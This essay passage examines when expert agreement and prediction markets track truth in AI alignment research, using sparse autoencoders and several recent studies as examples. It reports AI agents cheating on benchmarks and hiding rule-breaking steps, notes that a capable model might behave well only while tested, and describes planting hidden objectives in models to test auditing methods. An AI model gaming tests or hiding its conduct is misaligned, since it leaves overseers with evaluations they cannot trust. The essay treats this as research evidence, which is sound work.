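A young field has settled too few claims for anyone to measure how often its experts are right, but an outsider can still look at how the experts came to agree. Miller's *When is consensus knowledge based?* discusses a test proposed by the philosopher Alvin Goldman. A second expert's agreement adds weight to a claim only if she is more likely to agree when the claim is true than when it is false. This is the requirement that *s* exceed *f*, applied to one person. A disciple who repeats whatever his guru says fails the test, because he would agree either way.

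Agreement among experts is much stronger evidence when they judge independently. Suppose that each of ten experts accepts 70 per cent of true claims and 40 per cent of false ones, and that all ten accept a claim that had an even chance of being true. The claim is 99.6 per cent likely to be true if they judged it independently, but only 64 per cent likely if nine of them copied the tenth. A contract settled by their vote would pay $1 in both cases.

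### Longino, Tucker and Miller

The philosopher of science Helen Longino starts from the gap between data and theory. Data may show that two things go together, while the theory says that one causes the other, and scientists bridge the gap with background assumptions. They easily overlook an assumption that all of them share. Longino, in *Cognitive and Non-Cognitive Values in Science*, therefore sets four conditions that a community must meet before its consensus can count as knowledge:

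- It has recognised forums for criticising evidence, methods and reasoning.
- Its beliefs change over time in response to that criticism.
- It has public standards that critics can appeal to, although critics may challenge the standards too.
- Its members have equal intellectual authority, so that agreement does not come from political or economic power or from shutting out dissenters. (A beginner need not have the same say as an expert on every question.)

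Miller's *The Social Epistemology of Consensus and Dissent* collects the main objections to these norms. Goldman argued that creationists with their own peer-reviewed journals would meet them on a loose reading, and that evolutionary biologists would fail them on a strict one because they do not engage with creationists. Miriam Solomon and Alan Richardson objected that scientists have gained knowledge without following the norms, and that a right to criticise does not ensure that anyone uses it. Some psychological studies find that critical discussion leads groups towards the truth, while others find that it makes groups more extreme. Solomon and Cass Sunstein conclude that it is better to pool judgments people formed separately. A market only partly does this, since each trader can see the price earlier traders produced.

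Aviezer Tucker's *Our Knowledge of the Past* is about historians, the people Hanson wanted as judges. Tucker asks what best explains their agreement, and argues that consensus indicates knowledge when the group is uncoerced, large enough, and so varied that no shared interest, ideology or loyalty could account for it. His example is evolution, which people of many faiths and none accept, whereas most creationists are American Protestants who read the Bible literally.

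Godfrey (2025), in *How to Recognize a Trustworthy Consensus*, quotes Tucker's example of a group that is too small. Four scientists agree, but they are a professor, her assistant, her former student and a colleague who needs her vote to get tenure. Tucker thinks a few hundred people in different places, institutions and professions are usually enough. If only a handful of experts understand a question, they may well know the answer, but an outsider has to follow their reasoning to find out whether they are right. One of Godfrey's readers objected that a captured field can still appear to satisfy a checklist like Tucker's.

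Solomon objects that several unrelated biases can push people towards the same view. Tucker replies that this is unlikely when there are many biases. For example, if each of five groups has an 80 per cent chance of leaning towards a given view, all five will do so only 33 per cent of the time. Miller answers that this calculation assumes complete agreement. Tucker did define consensus that way in a 2003 paper, but Miller rejects the definition because complete agreement hardly ever occurs in practice. If each of 100 scientists has a 95 per cent chance of holding a view, there is less than a 1 per cent chance that all of them hold it, but about a 97 per cent chance that more than 90 do.

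Miller's example is peptic ulcers. For about thirty years from the mid-1950s, medical researchers agreed that excess stomach acid caused them. A prominent scientist had published what looked like a refutation of the rival bacterial theory, whose supporters had much lower status. Accepted physiology suggested that bacteria could not survive in the stomach. Drug companies also earned more from antacids that patients took for years than they would from a single course of antibiotics. In 1984 Barry Marshall infected himself with the bacteria and cured himself with antibiotics, and he later shared a Nobel Prize for the work. A contract settled by medical opinion in 1980 would have paid those who bet against the bacterial theory.

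Miller argues that knowledge is the best explanation for a consensus when three conditions hold together: the members share standards of evidence, several different kinds of evidence all seem to support the claim, and the people who agree are socially diverse. To show why diversity matters, he imagines that many kinds of study all find passive smoking harmless, but the tobacco industry turns out to have funded every one of them. The studies still agree, but the funding now explains their agreement better than knowledge does.

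Jacob Stegenga disputes the last condition. He thinks that rigorous methods for assessing evidence can serve the same purpose, and that too much diversity makes it harder to constrain people's judgments. Miller doubts that such methods constrain interpretation enough. This is also why he requires only that the evidence *seem* to agree, since scientists have no single accepted way of weighing different kinds of evidence. That weaker requirement matters for a market because, if the traders and judges share a blind spot, the evidence will seem to all of them to agree.

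In *Consensus in Science*, Solomon (2001) argues that consensus has no special connection with truth, because science has often progressed without it. This is a good reason not to treat disagreement as failure, but it doesn't show that every agreement is uninformative. Traders in a market still have to judge which agreements are worth betting on.

### Agreement in public

Experts may also agree in public on something they dispute in private. Miller treats consensus as a joint decision to let a claim stand as the group's position, which doesn't require every member to believe it. His example is a 1956 report by the US National Academy of Sciences on the biological effects of radiation. The geneticists who drafted it differed widely about safe doses but hid their disagreement. They feared physicists would otherwise claim authority over radiation safety, and they thought the public could not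 cope with scientific uncertainty.

A contract settled by the published report would have paid out on the geneticists' public show of agreement. A confidential survey of them might have found no consensus, so a trader would have needed to know which of the two the judges planned to use.

### The condition a pre-paradigmatic field lacks

Longino and Miller both require shared standards, which a pre-paradigmatic field lacks by definition. Miller takes his version directly from Kuhn. It requires members to share three things that a paradigm supplies: a formalism, a basic picture of what exists, and model solutions they accept as examples of good evidence.

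Tucker has no such condition, so a large, free and varied group could meet his conditions even if its members meant different things by the same words. Miller describes a similar case, the 1994 United Nations population conference in Cairo. According to one analysis, delegates could sign the same document because each country could interpret terms such as "family planning" in its own way.

Experts can also mean different things by "alignment", because the word covers all three ideals that Jha and colleagues separated. Suppose a contract pays if a panel judges that a training method "makes models more aligned". One member may vote yes because the model makes fewer mistakes, and another because she thinks it is less likely to seek power. The vote is unanimous and the contract pays in full, although neither member has endorsed the other's claim. The panel could also split evenly even if its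 members agreed about the result of every experiment.

But Miller says that all his conditions, including shared standards, are a matter of degree. Physicists disagree about what quantum mechanics means but share its mathematics, so a knowledge-based consensus can cover its predictions but not its interpretation. Different paradigms can also share standards. Statisticians calculate an average in the same way whether they are studying people or particles. Empirical alignment research borrows controls, confidence intervals and benchmarks from machine learning, so people from rival schools can agree on what an experiment found, though they share far fewer standards for judging what it implies about a future system.

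### Size, variety and openness in alignment

The field as a whole is probably large enough to meet Tucker's size condition. Stephen McAleese estimated in 2025 that about 600 people worked full time on technical AI safety. But much smaller groups work on many of the field's questions. If only a dozen people understand a theoretical research programme, and several of them trained together, their agreement is closer to that of Tucker's four scientists.

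Surveys show that AI researchers disagree about fundamentals. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found two broad camps, one that regarded AI as a controllable tool and another that regarded it as an agent that people might fail to control. Yet 78 per cent of all respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21 per cent had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as resources and self-preservation. The least worried respondents were also the least familiar with such ideas.

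That last result could mean that learning the arguments persuades people, or that people who are already worried are more likely to study them. A panel of alignment specialists would know the arguments better than a panel of general machine-learning researchers, but its members would also have chosen the field, often because they found those arguments convincing. If only the specialists accept a claim, an outsider cannot easily tell whether their agreement comes from knowledge or self-selection.

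Money and jobs in the field come from relatively few places. Coefficient Giving, known as Open Philanthropy until late 2025, has long been the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety work. A few AI companies employ many of the leading researchers and control the most capable models, and some newcomers enter the field through those companies' programmes. The study of automated researchers by Chen and colleagues came from Anthropic, its fellowship programme and the University of California, Berkeley. Anthropic's model, Claude, proposed the training methods and checked the code.

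By Miller's reasoning about tobacco money, the same finding from people with no tie to Anthropic would add more evidence than another from inside the company, though none of this shows that the result is wrong. Outsiders can repeat much of the study, because the researchers published their code and benchmarks and trained small models from several other developers. They cannot so easily repeat one further experiment, in which Claude helped to train an early version of another Claude model.

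Limited access to models also restricts criticism from outside. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, wanted to test the strongest models available but could not use Anthropic's best, because the company had deliberately limited that model's abilities in frontier AI research. Longino's equality of intellectual authority is hard to achieve when one side of an argument owns the models being studied.

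However, the same paper is good evidence of openness. Its two dozen authors include academics, independent researchers and staff of the UK AI Security Institute. The core team disclosed that some of its members are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent, and it reported where co-authors disagreed with its interpretation. Alignment researchers also often criticise one another in public, on sites such as LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. Sharkey's attack on a label his own colleagues commonly used is typical.

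Overall, AI alignment does fairly well on Longino's first condition, having a place for criticism. It does less well on the variety of its employers and funders, and worst on shared standards. These weaknesses matter more for some claims than for others.

### Which alignment claims can a test settle?

A computer can settle some contracts almost without help. For each alignment failure, Chen and colleagues took the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score, and measured how much of it a new method closed. A model that rises from 0.4 to 0.7, where 1 is perfect, has closed half the gap. They combined the results from each failure's three to five benchmarks using a geometric mean, which falls to zero if any benchmark fails to improve. A method that closed 80 per cent of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third would score zero, although its ordinary average would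 be 53 per cent.

The choice of test still matters. When the AI agents optimised only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise. A market that paid out on that benchmark could have predicted the score perfectly without indicating whether the failure was fixed. The agents also cheated in 2.4 per cent of 1,601 monitored runs, and the researchers excluded those runs. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a luckier score, some built training data that imitated the benchmark, and some concealed a step that broke the rules. Any of these could make a contract settled by experiment pay out on a false result.

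Some of the claims go beyond the original benchmarks. The best methods also reduced almost every failure in Petri, an automated audit that tests a model in adversarial conversations, and they still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. About 2,400 training examples brought an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 close to the released version's alignment scores. Chen and colleagues caution that this result covers only the ten failures they measured and does not directly apply to alignment overall.

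Experts can be poor judges even when results are relatively easy to measure. For the study, 28 paid researchers, with an average of two and a half years in AI safety, proposed ways to fix seven of the failures. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven. On three, no human idea both preserved the model's general capabilities and scored above zero. The comparison is unfair to the humans, who could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the AI's figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. But it suggests that a panel of experienced researchers, asked in advance which methods would work, would make many mistakes that a few hours of testing could correct.

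Some claims that now rest on judgment can be tested later. Nobody can yet test whether a method will work on a model a hundred times larger than today's, but someone may be able to in a few years, and a contract could stay open until then. Waiting doesn't help with the claim that an approach will hold for systems more capable than any tested so far, because that claim is always about the next system. Tests on existing systems are relevant only if the next system will resemble them in the right ways, and a more capable system might recognise a test and behave well only while it lasts.

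Carlsmith distinguishes empirical from conceptual research. An experiment can show whether a method lowered a deception score, but whether a low score today is a reason to trust a much more capable system is a largely conceptual question, which experts have to reason about without feedback from that system. Developers care most about conceptual claims like this when they decide whether to deploy something new, yet these are the claims that least meet the conditions for treating expert agreement as evidence of truth. The lines of evidence all come from less capable systems, and the schools disagree about what would count as good evidence.

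### Sparse autoencoders

Most claims lie between these extremes. Expert opinion can respond to experiments even when a field has no agreed definition of its basic objects, as it did with sparse autoencoders, a method for finding interpretable features inside a model.

Single neurons in a language model often respond to many unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller-purpose network that rewrites the model's internal activity as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. If **x** is the list of numbers that represents the activity at one point in the model, the autoencoder approximates it as

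**x** ≈ **b** + *f*<sub>1</sub>**d**<sub>1</sub> + *f*<sub>2</sub>**d**<sub>2</sub> + … + *f*<sub>n</sub>**d**<sub>n</sub>

Here **b** is a fixed starting point, each **d** is a direction in the dictionary, and each *f* is how strongly that direction is active. Training rewards a close approximation and penalises using many directions at once, so most *f* values are zero for any given text. Researchers hope that each direction, or feature, will then correspond to one concept that people can recognise.

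Early results were exciting. In October 2023, *Towards Monosemanticity*, by Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic, reported breaking down 512 neurons of a very small model into more than 4,000 features, including ones for DNA sequences and legal language. In May 2024, *Scaling Monosemanticity*, by Templeton and colleagues, reported extracting millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and strengthening it made the model describe itself as the bridge. OpenAI and Google DeepMind trained large autoencoders on their own models the same year.

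These experiments showed that many features were interpretable and affected the model's behaviour, but not that the method was better than simpler ones at a practical task. *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders On Downstream Tasks*, published by Google DeepMind's interpretability team in March 2025, tested this by comparing methods for detecting harmful intent in users' requests. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on the model's internal activity, performed almost perfectly, even on kinds of request absent from its training data. Probes that used a small number of autoencoder features did clearly worse on those unfamiliar requests. The team decided to give basic research on sparse autoencoders lower priority.

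The replies mostly narrowed the claim. That same month, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic described an exercise in which teams had to find a hidden objective that the researchers had trained into a model. Three of the four teams succeeded. Sparse autoencoders were among the tools available to them, but the objective could also be found without them. In June, *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*, by Peng, Movva and colleagues, argued that a probe is better when people know what they are looking for and an autoencoder helps when they don't. Google DeepMind's team had also said that the method was not useless, and in December 2025 the company released a new collection of autoencoders for its Gemma 3 models.

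Suppose a contract had paid according to the share of leading interpretability researchers who accepted a claim. Nobody polled them at the time, so the verdicts below are guesses.

| Date of verdict | "Sparse autoencoders are a promising route to safer AI" | "They detect harmful requests better than simple probes" |
|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Probably near $1 | Uncertain, since few had compared them |
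| April 2025 | Perhaps around half | Near $0 |
| December 2025 | Depends on how judges read "promising route" | Near $0 |

A trader who doubted the method in June 2024 would probably have lost money on the broad claim if it had settled that month, and made money if it had settled the following spring. Opinion changed in less than a year because someone could run a decisive experiment on a narrow version of the question, whereas Wegener's supporters waited half a century for a comparable change on continental drift. The team that published the experiment had invested heavily in the method, so the episode also meets Longino's demand that beliefs change in response to criticism.

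The experiment did much less to settle the broad claim. Doing poorly at detecting harmful requests is weak evidence about whether the method can find unknown concepts, so judges who marked down the whole method in April 2025 may have gone too far. In June, Sharkey, who had helped introduce the method, still listed the lack of a satisfactory definition of a "feature" as an unsolved problem. Without such a definition, researchers can agree that an autoencoder is useful and still disagree about whether it has found anything that the model uses as a unit.

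### When the judges have their own answer

Kirgis and colleagues took the central question from each of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions and gave it to an AI agent. They then had original authors, who knew the questions best, grade the agents' answers as conference reviewers would. One question was how to control the personas that a language model adopts. The other was how to detect when a table of data has drifted from the kind a model can handle. The agents had six days, $3,000 of credit for running the model, and access to powerful processors and the web. They could not look up the answers because nobody had published them.

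Both papers failed. The persona paper scored 2 on a scale from 1 to 6, and the other scored 1. The agents had done all the engineering, but they rejected promising ideas after small tests on synthetic or hand-picked data and presented the failures as findings. Viet Nguyen, who graded the second paper, objected that its agent had tried a few signals without success and concluded that no such signal could exist.

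These judges had unusual expertise, since they had spent months on the same questions. They were also interested parties who knew that an AI had written the papers, had already chosen their own approach, and co-authored the study that reported their verdicts. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge these risks but consider the papers so poor that bias is unlikely to explain the result. AI reviewing tools raised many of the same criticisms, which offers some support for this view. But one tool recommended accepting early drafts that others criticised severely, so whether a contract on those drafts paid out could have depended on which tool settled it.

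Both papers were bad, so the study cannot show whether any of the reviewers would have recognised a good one. Kirgis and colleagues make this point about the AI reviews, which may have detected poor quality or simply rejected everything, but it applies to the human judges too. In the earlier model, two rejections of bad work suggest that *f* is low but provide no information about *s*.

Before the experiment, the team also asked twelve collaborators for forecasts. Their median estimate was a 30 per cent chance that a paper would earn at least a weak acceptance, and most expected the agents to lack creativity and judgment, as the reviewers later found. But they were wrong about the engineering, where nine of the eleven who answered expected the agents to get stuck in errors they could not resolve. Seven of eleven also expected the agents to manipulate or cherry-pick results, but the team found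 no significant evidence of this. A market on the verdict alone would have made these forecasters look well informed, because it would not have tested their mistaken beliefs about how the agents would fail.

Kirgis and colleagues released the expert reviews so that others could dispute them. But when the study appeared, one of the two original papers and the agent's attempt at it were still private, so outsiders could check only one of the two verdicts against the work.

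## Can a market fix in place the view it forecasts?

The model of *s* and *f* assumed that the judges ignore the price. Even if they do, the price can still influence their verdict, because funders and researchers can act on it long before the judges decide. Suppose a field has two rival approaches, A and B, and most of its members favour A. Traders expect the field to go on accepting A, so a contract on A trades high. A foundation takes the high price as a sign that A is sound and gives it most of the available money, and students choose supervisors who work on it. Ten years later there is a lot of evidence about A and very little about B, so the judges find A better supported and the contract pays out.

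Everyone in this story forecast correctly and judged honestly, yet B could have been right throughout. Peng wrote in *Prediction Markets for Science* that scientists' consensus after repeated experiments ultimately determines whether a hypothesis is true. But in this story, nobody had the money to run the experiments that would have favoured B. AI alignment may be especially vulnerable to this problem because one philanthropic funder and a few companies pay for much of the work, so only those few would need to base their funding on the market price.

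### A model of the loop

A simple model with invented numbers shows how strong the effect has to be. Let B be right, and let a contract pay $1 if the field still accepts A after *N* years. Funders give A a share of their money equal to the contract's price and give B the rest. If B had all the money, the chance of finding evidence that converts the field would be *h* in any one year, and with a smaller share the chance shrinks in proportion. A therefore survives each year with probability 1 − *h*(1 − price), and it has to survive *N* years in a row:

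price = (1 − *h*(1 − price))<sup>*N*</sup>

A price that satisfies this equation is self-consistent, meaning that it produces the funding that makes it a correct forecast.

Suppose *h* is 0.05 and the contract runs for ten years. If it starts at 50 cents, B gets half the money and has a 2.5 per cent chance each year, so A has a 78 per cent chance of surviving the decade. Traders bid the price up to 78 cents. But then B gets only 22 per cent of the money, which raises the contract's value to 89 cents and cuts B's share again. The price settles only at $1, where B has no funding and therefore no chance of displacing A, even if every trader knows that B is right.

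If *h* is 0.2, the price settles near 16 cents instead. A price of $1 would also be self-consistent, since B would get no money, but it wouldn't last. If the price fell to 99 cents, B would get 1 per cent of the money and a 2 per cent chance of converting the field within ten years. The contract would then be worth only 98 cents, so traders would sell, and B's share would keep growing.

The threshold is *N*·*h* = 1. When B has a small share *x* of the money, the chance that the field converts to B in time is roughly *N*·*h*·*x*. A contract against A costs *x*, so traders sell it if *N*·*h* is below 1 and buy it if above.

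| *h* | Years to settlement | How funders treat B | Price of the contract on A | B's share of funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 10 | Follow the price | $1.00 | 0% |
| 0.05 | 10 | Follow the price, but never below 20% | $0.90 | 20% |
| 0.05 | 30 | Follow the price | $0.40 | 60% |
| 0.20 | 10 | Follow the price | $0.16 | 84% |

Guaranteeing B a fifth of the money raises its chance from zero to about 10 per cent. A later settlement date has a larger effect in this example, which is a point in favour of Hanson's century-long contracts. Pre-paradigmatic fields probably have a low *h*, because evidence that persuades one school may not persuade the others. But *h* also varies within a field. Interpretability researchers changed their minds about sparse autoencoders in less than a year, whereas an argument about systems nobody has built might take decades to persuade anyone.

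The model assumes that funders divide their money once, at the start, and keep to that division, which makes the market look better than it otherwise would. If they instead divide it again each year according to the current price of the same contract, A wins for any *h* below 1. In the final year, with an *h* of 0.2, a price of 90 cents would leave B with a 2 per cent chance, so the contract would be worth 98 cents. Traders would bid it up, funders would cut B again, and the price would end at $1. Traders who foresee this give B no chance in the final year, and the same reasoning then applies to the year before it. Funders could avoid the problem by opening a new ten-year contract every year and following only the newest.

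In another respect the model may be too harsh, because it assumes that work on A never turns up evidence against A. Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin (2026) explain in *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?* that philosophers of science disagree about this. Kuhn described communities that work within one theory until contrary evidence forces them out of it. Paul Feyerabend argued that an accepted theory's failures often show only when it is compared with an incompatible rival, so a community with a single theory tends to miss them. If Kuhn is right, generous funding for A will eventually expose its failures, but on Feyerabend's view someone has to fund B for that to happen.

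### What a dissenter can win

Funders can withhold money from a minority view even without a market, and the usual defence of markets is that they at least pay people to disagree. Hanson suspected that some geologists of Wegener's time found continental drift plausible but thought that saying so would damage their careers. In a market, they could have bought contracts on drift anonymously and raised the price. Such bets can also be very profitable, since a contract against a view trading at 90 cents costs only 10 cents.

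Anonymous trading also makes it harder to suppress evidence. Hanson imagined a food company faced with good evidence that peanut butter is deadly. Such a company usually pays for several competing studies, which leave the public unsure what to believe. In a market, it would have to spend money to hold the price down, with no obvious limit on the cost. Its employees, who know it is bluffing, could quietly bet against it, and other investors would join them once word got out.

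A market can insure people who work on unpopular ideas. When two chemists announced in 1989 that they had achieved nuclear fusion at room temperature, anyone who founded a company on the discovery risked both that the physics was wrong and that they would fail to develop it. Hanson pointed out that such a founder could have covered the first risk by betting against cold fusion. Similarly, a young researcher could work on B while holding contracts on A. But if many did so, their purchases would raise A's price, and funders who followed the price would give B less.

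How a market compares with peer review depends on *h*. Suppose a committee of A's supporters gives B a tenth of the money. If *h* is 0.2, B has an 18 per cent chance of converting the field within ten years under the committee and an 84 per cent chance if funders follow the market. If *h* is 0.05, the chances are 5 per cent and zero. A market could therefore be much better than a mildly tolerant committee where evidence persuades people quickly, but worse where it doesn't.

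A determined dissenter doesn't have to wait for the funders. Hanson (1995), in *Reply to Comments on Could Gambling Save Science?*, called the money in a subsidised market-maker an "information prize" because it goes to whoever first brings relevant information, even if nobody else ever trades. He thought patrons could offer such prizes on every important problem they could think of, since they lose little if nobody claims one.

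Suppose that funding B fully for ten years would cost $2 million and have a 40 per cent chance of converting the field, the chance implied by an *h* of 0.05. To break even, the dissenter needs contracts that pay $5 million if she succeeds. With A trading near $1, those contracts would cost her little. But someone would have to stake nearly $5 million against her for almost no return, which ordinary traders are unlikely to do. A patron could do it through a market-maker, but would then be paying for research on B after all, though only if the research succeeded.

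A dissenter profits only if the field changes its mind before the contract settles, or seems likely enough to do so that the price moves and the dissenter can sell. Supporters of Wegener's theory of continental drift would have lost on any contract that settled in 1950.

Hanson considered the danger that people would defer to a published consensus with little thought behind it. He answered that people could recognize such a market by its few traders, and that anyone who noticed the pattern could make money by correcting it. He also saw every trade as a small act of dissent, because it implies that the current price is wrong. His answer works if the judges eventually find out that the crowd was mistaken, but a trader who corrects the crowd loses money if the judges are part of it.

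### Secrecy and the institutions of science

In passages that Hanson quotes in *Compare Institutions To Institutions, Not To Perfection*, Thicke warned that if these markets became profitable, scientists would move towards the short-term, quantitative questions that suit a market and that industry already encourages. They might do so for the reputation even if the profits were small. They might also withhold important data in order to trade on it.

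Hanson repeated his point that every institution works better on short-term questions, so markets need not shift attention any further toward them. Every institution also has to offer incentives, and any incentive gives people a reason to withhold information until revealing it benefits them most. Academics already hide results from competitors until they can publish.

This shows that secrecy also occurs outside markets, but not how much of it each system produces. A scientist normally gets credit for a result only by publishing it, whereas Hanson's neutrino laboratory kept its result secret until it had bought its contracts. The delay could be short, because the laboratory can sell at a profit only after it has convinced other people. But Hanson admitted in 1990 that someone unsure what a piece of information implies might be tempted to withhold it and wait.

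The economist Arthur Diamond thought the problem was worse than Hanson had acknowledged, because a shrewd scientist would buy slowly to avoid alerting traders who watch for patterns. In his 1995 reply, Hanson proposed letting people make one large trade with the market-maker on the same terms as a series of small ones. A scientist content to take her profit from the patron could then buy everything at once and would have no reason to delay publication.

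Markets that settle on later opinion can still reward researchers for hiding evidence. A reader of *Fixing Academia Via Prediction Markets* objected that bets on a future consensus encourage researchers to hide data and publish false results, and someone replied in the comments that academics already have many incentives to do so. But a panel can judge only the evidence it sees, whereas a replication goes ahead whatever anyone hides. If A trades at 90 cents, a laboratory that holds no contracts and finds evidence against A does best to bet against A and publish. A laboratory with a large stake in A might do better to hide the finding and collect at settlement, and the people who work on A are likely to have the largest stakes.

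Saana Jukola and Henrik Roeland Visser raised another objection, which Hanson quoted on his blog, Overcoming Bias. They argued that a market produces only a probability, while peer reviewers give reasons and their criticism guards against an individual researcher's blind spots. Hanson answered that nobody proposes to stop scientists from criticising one another, which they did long before peer review became common in the twentieth century. His answer is fair as long as people keep reading the criticism. A funder who reads only the price will not learn which assumption the case for A depends on, and so will not know which experiment to pay for.

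### Do forecasts change what researchers do?

The loop needs people to act on prices, and there is little evidence about how often they would. In the clearest case, the organisers of an experiment committed themselves to doing so. In *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market* (Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025), 162 social scientists traded on whether 41 published experiments would replicate. The traders knew that the team would test the 12 experiments with the highest final prices, the 12 with the lowest and two chosen at random, and leave the other 15 untested.

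So prices can direct the gathering of evidence, at least when researchers agree to it in advance. But this design works against the loop, because the studies that traders trusted least were certain to be tested, and the tests, rather than opinion, decided the result. A funder copying it would pay for work on the least favoured approaches as well as the most favoured. The experiment provides little evidence of what funders would do if the prices were published and they were left to decide for themselves.

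Simulations offer some evidence about the rest of the loop. *Conformity in Scientific Networks* (2018) describes a framework that the philosopher Kevin Zollman applied to scientific communities in 2007. Each simulated scientist starts with random beliefs about two options, such as treatments for a disease, and in every round tests only the one she currently thinks is better. She then updates her beliefs using her own results and those of her neighbours in the network. Over time the community tends towards consensus, but it can settle on the worse treatment. If the better one does badly in a few early trials, everyone may stop using it, and nobody then collects the results that would show it is better.

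*Nothing Deceives Like Success* (Louis and Dubova, 2026) uses 2,301 simulations to study what happens when scientists copy whichever theories look best. Each simulated scientist's theory is a small neural network fitted to the data she has gathered, mostly where her theory already does well. Scientists with poor theories copy parts of more successful ones. The scientists can measure success only on data they already have, but Louis and Dubova could also test each theory on fresh samples from the simulated world.

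The simulated scientists consistently overestimated how good their theories were, and more so when they strongly preferred to copy successful colleagues. Copying removed bad theories efficiently but narrowed the range the community explored, so the scientists missed better ones. When they adjusted their copying to maximise apparent success, actual success fell. These effects arose without money, prestige or careers. A market price would be one more measure of apparent success for people to copy, although the simulated scientists, unlike traders, had no way to profit from disagreement.

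The simulations by Hallgren and colleagues are more encouraging. They modelled the eighteenth-century dispute between the phlogiston theory, which predicts that a burning solid loses mass because it releases a substance, and the oxygen theory, which says it can gain mass. In one version the solid gained mass, but only eight of the 16 simulated scientists observed this. The other eight observed how much gas the solid took up. When the groups told each other only what each theory would predict, the gas observers came to favour phlogiston and the mass observers favoured oxygen. When they also shared how strongly they supported each theory, both groups came to favour oxygen.

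A market price is a public report of how strongly people support a theory, so this result suggests that prices could help a correct minority view spread. Unlike in Zollman's framework, Hallgren and colleagues' simulated scientists keep receiving the same observations whatever they believe. Publishing a price may therefore help a field as long as the price isn't also used to decide who gets to run experiments. This is only a conjecture, since none of these simulations includes a market or a funder.

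### AI systems trained on approval

Some AI systems now learn directly from a field's opinions. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained one model to predict which papers will attract citations and used it to train another to propose research. They formed 720,341 pairs from 2.1 million papers published up to 2024, matching the papers by field and date, with one paper in each pair cited significantly more than the other. The first model, Scientific Judge, reads the titles and abstracts of both papers and is rewarded for picking the more cited one. The second, Scientific Thinker, reads a highly cited paper and proposes several follow-up ideas. Scientific Judge compares each idea with all the others, and the reward for an idea is the share of comparisons it wins.

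The most accurate version of Scientific Judge picked the more cited paper in 82.7 per cent of test pairs, up from 69.7 per cent before training. GPT-5.4, a much more general model, scored 81.6 per cent. Scientific Judge did about as well on papers published in 2025, after its training data ended. On measures it had not trained on, it picked the paper with the better review scores at a leading machine-learning conference 88.5 per cent of the time, and the paper with more online attention 86.3 per cent of the time. It forecasts opinion impressively well, but the results also suggest that citing researchers, reviewers and online readers reward many of the same qualities, which do not necessarily include a sound method.

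Three other language models judged the ideas from Scientific Thinker, and by majority vote preferred them to the untrained model's ideas in 81.5 per cent of cases. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that nobody carried out the proposed research, and that some papers attract few citations at first but become highly influential later. Papers on an unpopular approach that turns out to be right would probably follow this pattern, so a model trained on early citations would learn to avoid such approaches.

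Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact*, also trained a model to predict citations and used it to reward an idea generator. To avoid the circularity of evaluating the ideas with the same model, they compared the generated ideas with historical ones that had the same research goal. The trained generator did better than the versions it started from. But the comparison gave more weight to historical ideas with more citations, so the evaluation still depended on what other researchers had chosen to cite.

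By contrast, the AI agents in the study by Chen and colleagues proposed alignment methods that then had to improve benchmark scores. Benchmarks can mislead too, but a popular idea that doesn't work will usually fail them. SCORE's automated systems showed that skill at predicting human judgments does not guarantee any skill at recognising sound work.

If many researchers took their ideas from a system like Scientific Thinker, they could create a feedback loop even without a market. They would write more papers on approaches that had already attracted citations, those papers would cite earlier work on the same approaches, and the next version of the system would learn from the new citations. A market at least lets someone who thinks the favoured approach is wrong bet against it, whereas a researcher who disagrees with Scientific Judge can only ignore its advice. An inexpensive check would be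 to give Scientific Judge the 164 papers that SCORE tried to replicate and see whether it prefers those that replicated successfully.

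## Can the payout depend on something other than the field's opinion?

A market organiser who distrusts a field's judgment can try to base payouts on something else. Proposals include experiments, reports from later traders, the difference between what people answer and what they expect others to answer, judges from outside the field, and random audits. Several of these work well against a careless panel or a dishonest trader, but it is harder to find one that still pays the right people when the traders and the judges make the same mistake.

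### Replacing a broad claim with an experiment

Suppose a contract pays if experts judge an interpretability method sound. The method's developers say it can reveal undisclosed rules that a language model follows. To settle the bet by experiment, the organiser has to replace "sound" with a result that anyone could check. The test should use a held-out task, one whose material the developers have never seen.

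The developers would first freeze their code. A separate team then takes 20 copies of an openly available model and tosses a coin for each. On heads, the team trains the copy to follow a secret rule, such as favouring one company's products whenever a user mentions money. On tails, it gives the copy similar training without a rule. Testers who don't know how the coins fell apply the method and say which copies have a rule. The contract pays $1 if they classify at least 16 of the 20 correctly by a stated date.

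Testers who guessed would pass 0.6 per cent of the time. Testers using the method would pass 24 per cent of the time if it gave the right answer for 70 per cent of models, and 96 per cent of the time if it did so for 90 per cent. Testers might also do well just by chatting with the models, so the organiser should add a second contract that pays only if testers with the method beat a team without it.

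A market like this can expose a shared mistake about the result. If every expert believes in the method, the contract might trade at $0.95. If the testers then classify only 11 copies correctly, the contract pays nothing, and whoever bought the other side for $0.05 receives $1. The field would learn it had been wrong even if only an automated market-maker held the other side.

Thicke's warning that a measurable outcome can distort a theory applies here, because the contract leaves out much of what researchers meant by "sound". They wanted to know whether the method finds goals that arise on their own in ordinary training, and a planted rule may be much easier to find. They also wanted an account of how a model works, but the testers need only say whether a rule exists. All 20 copies come from one existing model, but the developers may hope to use the method on far more capable ones. A method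 could also fail this test and still be useful, as defenders of sparse autoencoders argued after Google DeepMind's negative results.

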